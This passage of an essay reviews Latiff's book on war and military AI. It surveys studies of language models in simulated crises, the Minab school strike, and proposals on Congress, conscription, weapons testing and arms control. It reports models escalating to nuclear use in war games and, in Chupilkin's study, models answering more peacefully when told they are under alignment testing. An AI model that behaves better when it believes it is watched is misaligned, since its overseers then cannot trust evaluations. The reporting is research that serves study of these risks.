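Latiff's book came out before ChatGPT, and researchers have since tested language models in imaginary crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight invented countries interact for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

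In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with AI models in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the president. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, which is close to what Latiff fears.

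GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did, so the models were poor stand-ins for real people.

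Those models are long out of date. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings that student teams had received in four simulations. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random picking would have produced (17 to 33 per cent, since each choice had three to six options). Low agreement doesn't mean the models chose worse than the students, who were not statesmen, and the exercises had no correct answers.

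In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game that had a deadline.

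The deadline was a final turn after which the losing side could no longer recover. It raised the pressure to act but did not reduce the model's time to think, so the result does not clearly support Latiff's argument about haste. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

Payne's treatment of accidents is closer to Latiff's subject. His game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Three times a side reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and an accident turned each into all-out nuclear war. These games illustrate how little room for error remains once a crisis is that far advanced. They can't show how likely such an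 accident is, because Payne wrote the accidents into the rules.

The results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. On questions about how far to escalate, 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, but less than 2 per cent involved using them. Payne's players were trying to win a long contest, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

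The same study found that the models answered inconsistently. The researchers asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could not know that the next answer might be quite different.

Small changes of wording can also affect how willing a model is to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. A model that is told it is being tested may therefore look more peaceful than it will be in use. Without the added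 sentence, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor, including civilian deaths. Such models might reinforce human leaders' optimism about easy victory, which worries Latiff.

Users can use the same sensitivity to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game and told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model. A commander who wanted aggressive advice could also presumably write a different instruction.

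None of these experiments tested whether a hurried officer would follow a model's recommendation. Latiff describes this situation, and it remains the most useful one to test.

### Maven and the Minab strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how fast a force with such software can act. Both governments had already decided to attack, so the example is evidence about errors within a war, which fall under *jus in bello*, and not about how wars start.

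American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That rate doesn't show how long each decision took, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets well beforehand.

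Their first-day strikes hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so what is known of them comes from officials who spoke to the press.

The fullest of these accounts is in a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Years before the strike on the Iranian primary school, American intelligence had listed the site as military. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent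 information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

The software's share of the blame is therefore in dispute. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes the strike only to AI in its headline, but its text also lists flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but the software could still be partly to blame, because the person who gave the order may have assumed that Maven had already checked the target.

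## What does Latiff propose, and could it work?

Latiff wants to change how politicians decide on war, how much the public cares about it, how armed forces adopt new weapons and what governments agree with one another. His political and educational proposals might make leaders slower to choose war, but they would do little to prevent an accidental war, which he fears more. He relies on safer weapons and arms control to prevent one.

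### Votes and money

At the end of the book, in a passage Khan quotes, Latiff urges the public to insist on congressional authorisation whenever a president considers deploying American forces. Congress would separately approve and fund each new deployment "above a certain size", with "no more fighting wars on a credit card". Leaders would also have to explain the costs and benefits more fully.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 already requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to report to it within 48 hours and normally to stop within 60 days. But a president could finish a large air campaign before that deadline. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College writes in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. Latiff's rule would require Congress to vote before the fighting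 starts, when members can still say no without abandoning troops in combat.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on how it measures size. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the 1973 law, partly because American forces were in little danger. If Latiff's rule counted troops, a president could stay below the limit by sending drones, which the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study were much more willing to launch than a ground raid. A limit based on the number of strikes or the expected damage would suit Latiff's purpose better.

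Congress can also vote for a war that Latiff condemns, as it did in October 2002, when it authorised the Iraq war five months before the invasion. Funding a war separately doesn't prevent borrowing. Congress paid for much of the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan through bills outside the normal defence budget, and the government still borrowed the money. To avoid borrowing, Congress would have to raise taxes when it approved a war, as it did during the Korean War.

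### Education and military service

Latiff's proposal therefore depends on voters who will punish a careless decision. According to Notre Dame News, he blames voters' ignorance partly on poor civics teaching in high schools and partly on experts who talk mainly to one another. He wants experienced practitioners to help teach the next generation. In his reply to the critics, he also cites General George Marshall, who asked schools in his 1953 Nobel Peace Prize speech to teach the causes of past wars more scientifically and with less nationalism.

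However, Latiff writes that citizens can understand science well enough to make informed decisions. They often aren't interested, and the harder the subject, the more likely they are to give up. If that is right, better lessons won't achieve much unless people have a reason to pay attention.

On page 127, in a passage Jenkins quotes, Latiff says that if the United States is going to keep fighting endless wars, the simplest solution might be "some form of conscripted service". His closing recommendations also mention national service. In his reply, he says more firmly that everyone should have to serve, with "no exceptions", because this would force people to think about war and peace.

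The obvious objection is that the United States escalated the Vietnam War while it had a draft. Latiff answers that past drafts were inconsistent. Many young men avoided Vietnam through student deferments and other exemptions, so the draft spared many influential families. But conscription also gives a government more soldiers to use. Latiff himself quotes a petition from the First Vatican Council of 1870, in which forty churchmen complained of "huge standing and conscript armies" and warned of unjust wars.

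Universal service also has a practical problem. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, but the active-duty forces have only about 1.3 million members in total, so if everyone served, most would have to do civilian work. They would give up some time, but they would not expect a war to put them in danger, and the expectation of danger is supposed to make voters careful about going to war.

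### Drafting only those who vote for war

Jenkins agrees that a draft is simple but politically infeasible. He proposes a compromise in which the whole military-aged population votes on whether to go to war. If more than half of the voters say yes, the country goes to war, and the government may conscript only those who voted yes.

The vote has a precedent in the Ludlow Amendment, which supporters proposed several times between 1935 and 1940. It would have required a national referendum before the United States went to war, except in response to an attack on the country or its territories. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against bringing it up for debate. Jenkins found the other half of the proposal, drafting those who vote for war, in Robert Heinlein's novels.

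Jenkins likes the proposal because politicians would have to persuade half the electorate, and supporters of a war would accept its risks themselves. He cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan for the view that people would readily approve a clearly just war. He also sees the main flaw, which is that people could vote no to avoid the draft, even if they believe the war is just.

Suppose 60 million people vote yes and the army then drafts 600,000 of them. Each yes voter has a 1 per cent chance of being drafted, which is far higher than the chance that any one ballot decides a national referendum. A supporter of the war can therefore vote no, escape the draft and almost certainly leave the result unchanged. If enough supporters reason this way, even a justified war will lose the vote. Jenkins answers that people who support a policy that requires sacrifice should perhaps be the first to make it,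 but they would still have an incentive to leave the sacrifice to others.

The government would also need a record of how each person voted, which would end the secret ballot. People too old to fight would have no vote, although they would pay taxes for the war and might have children in it. Voters would lack the classified information that, as Jenkins notes, might make the case for war more compelling.

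Latiff thinks Jenkins's scheme would be no more workable than an ordinary draft. He grants that it seems fair to those who vote in favour, but says fairness isn't the point and objects that it would excuse everyone else. But he describes it as a vote on whether to have a draft, when Jenkins meant a vote on each war. He therefore has no reply to its most attractive feature, that it would stop some wars before anyone was conscripted.

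### How far would he slow new weapons?

Latiff would allow AI in weapons in the right circumstances and under proper command and control, weighing the risks and benefits of each application separately. This would slow adoption less than University of Notre Dame Press suggests when it describes the book as urging "extreme caution in the adoption of new weapons technology". Reichberg asked him whether making military machine learning safe was hopeless, in which case it might be best to ban it from targeting. Latiff replied that a ban on AI in weapons would be neither feasible nor advisable. He says such weapons are useful in combat and could give an advantage to the forces that lead in them.

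Latiff comes closest to asking for a pause when he says that scientists have policed themselves in the past until they found safe ways to work, and should do so again. He gives no example, but the best known is from 1974, when biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments until they agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year. A similar pause in military AI would delay research as well as deployment. He doesn't say how long it should last, which systems it should cover or what would end it.

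Latiff's most concrete proposal is to write binding requirements on autonomy and AI into Pentagon contracts, covering research, development, testing and deployment. Contractors do most of the Pentagon's research, and he says that "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless". The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy since 2012 and has published principles for AI, but when he wrote his reply it had not turned these into regulations or contract terms. He praises European rules for being specific and enforceable, but if he means the European Union's AI Act, it is a poor model because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

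Lucas, who is sceptical of much else in the book, wants something similar. He calls for a regime of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that would apply to an AI-enhanced weapon throughout its life. Verification checks whether engineers have built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Lucas wants the regime to find and correct weaknesses and to establish who is responsible for them. Latiff supports this wholeheartedly. Reichberg adds that the weapons' operators also need serious training.

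Such testing is difficult. Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95 per cent confident that a targeting system makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 uses. It needs about 30,000 trials in a row without an error (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even at one serious error per 10,000 uses, the system would make an average of 1.3 in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. The trials must also resemble the real war, where an enemy will try to fool the system, and a large software update may require starting the trials again. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that the Pentagon lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Without such tools, it may not be possible to carry out the tests that a contract demands.

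### What the Pentagon has done

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Lawfare explains that the directive requires an extra review by senior officials before certain weapons are developed but doesn't ban any, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does. Reichberg considers the review stringent and suspects that the Pentagon is more aware of the risks than Latiff allows.

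The review has large gaps, however. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive calls for "appropriate" human judgement without making clear what that means, and that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". A government that fears losing an arms race may often judge its need urgent. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed the review, so either no project had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. The directive concerns weapons, so decision-support systems such as Maven appear to fall outside it.

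The directive's future is uncertain. In June 2026 President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). That deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether a new version is in force.

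Other decisions have favoured speed. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. Latiff would be unlikely to welcome that, because he wants Congress to have more control over the armed forces.

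The team setting up the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows helped defeat a larger French army. Hegseth compared the longbow to cheap drones but, as Vincent notes, did not mention that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

Suppliers have also sought limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk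 Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Washington Examiner opinion column *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) supports a bipartisan bill in Congress that would set firmer rules. The bill would require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons and, for five years, require the military to check targets chosen by AI against a source that doesn't use AI. The check helps only if the other source is right. For example, checking against the American list that wrongly marked the Minab school as a military site would have confirmed the mistake.

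### Would restraint lose the war?

Lacey argues in Small Wars Journal that after 2030 AI will run the decisive opening battles, and that any military that keeps humans "in the loop" (approving each action) or "on the loop" (watching and able to intervene) will lose. He expects millions of software agents and drones to act within microseconds, so the forces of any side that slows down for a human will be shattered.

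He has some evidence that speed is increasing. He reports that Maven made targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again, which would be a fiftyfold gain. But these gains came from AI helping staff find and process targets while humans still gave the orders, so they don't show that removing those humans would win a war. The rest of his case is a scenario, and he admits that its systems might be brittle when they meet something outside their training data. They would also rewrite their own software during the fighting, so nobody could have tested the version in use.

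Lacey agrees with Latiff that the decision to start a war must remain human, and he points to false alarms that have brought the world close to nuclear war. Yet he also wants military systems to defend themselves without permission once an enemy begins fighting. If nobody has time to check whether the enemy has begun, that decision will fall to a machine. A broken satellite could then trigger both sides' automated defences and start the kind of accidental war that Lacey wants to prevent.

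Latiff doesn't have to reject all fast weapons to avoid this. A ship can shoot down incoming missiles automatically without being allowed to bomb the base that launched them. The defence needs to act within seconds, but the decision to retaliate can often wait. Requiring approval for a counterattack would be a disadvantage if the enemy could destroy the ship before anyone gave it. Limiting automatic fire to defence also wouldn't prevent every disaster, because a defensive system can hit an airliner.

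### Agreements with rivals

Lacey's argument makes it more pressing to answer Bratton's question about what good American restraint would do if Russia and China carried on. The answer depends on the proposal. A vote in Congress could prevent an unwise American war whatever China did, and a well-tested weapon is less likely to kill the soldiers who use it. But a country that accepts limits on speed alone may be worse off in a crisis.

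Reichberg thinks rivals could most easily agree on safety, since no government wants to harm its own people or start a war by mistake. He cites Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, who compares AI and cyber weapons to biological weapons because they can spread and harm friends and enemies alike. Reichberg considered Russia unlikely to join talks but thought China had shown interest, and he also wants to involve India, Israel and Turkey. Regan and Davidovic, whom he quotes, suggest that governments publish their criteria for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). If rivals could see that the United States was testing its weapons properly, they would have less reason to rush their own into service.

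Latiff wants arms control to cover cyber, autonomous and space weapons. He thinks the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needs updating. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and it does not prohibit a country from shooting down satellites from the ground. Cyber and autonomous weapons are harder to control because inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles. A software update may be enough to let a drone that now needs a human's approval operate without it.

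Reichberg wrote in 2024 that the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva had largely broken down. But on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

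Even strong rules on autonomous weapons would miss much of what worries Latiff. Reichberg argues that the Geneva talks should also cover decision-support systems, which are already widely used. He calls campaigns for a complete ban on autonomous weapons "increasingly quixotic" and would rather regulate how armed forces develop and use them.

Latiff thinks arms control needs political will, and governments have shown little of it. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Granieri (2025) wrote shortly before, in his review *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, that this would end an era of agreements between Washington and Moscow that had begun in 1963. He expected that any successor would have to include at least China as well, and found it hard to imagine such talks soon.

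A narrower agreement may be easier. Reichberg suggests that states keep computers out of command functions where an error would be intolerable, above all in nuclear command and control. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it left room for software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. The person in charge could still receive a false alarm, as happened in 1983.
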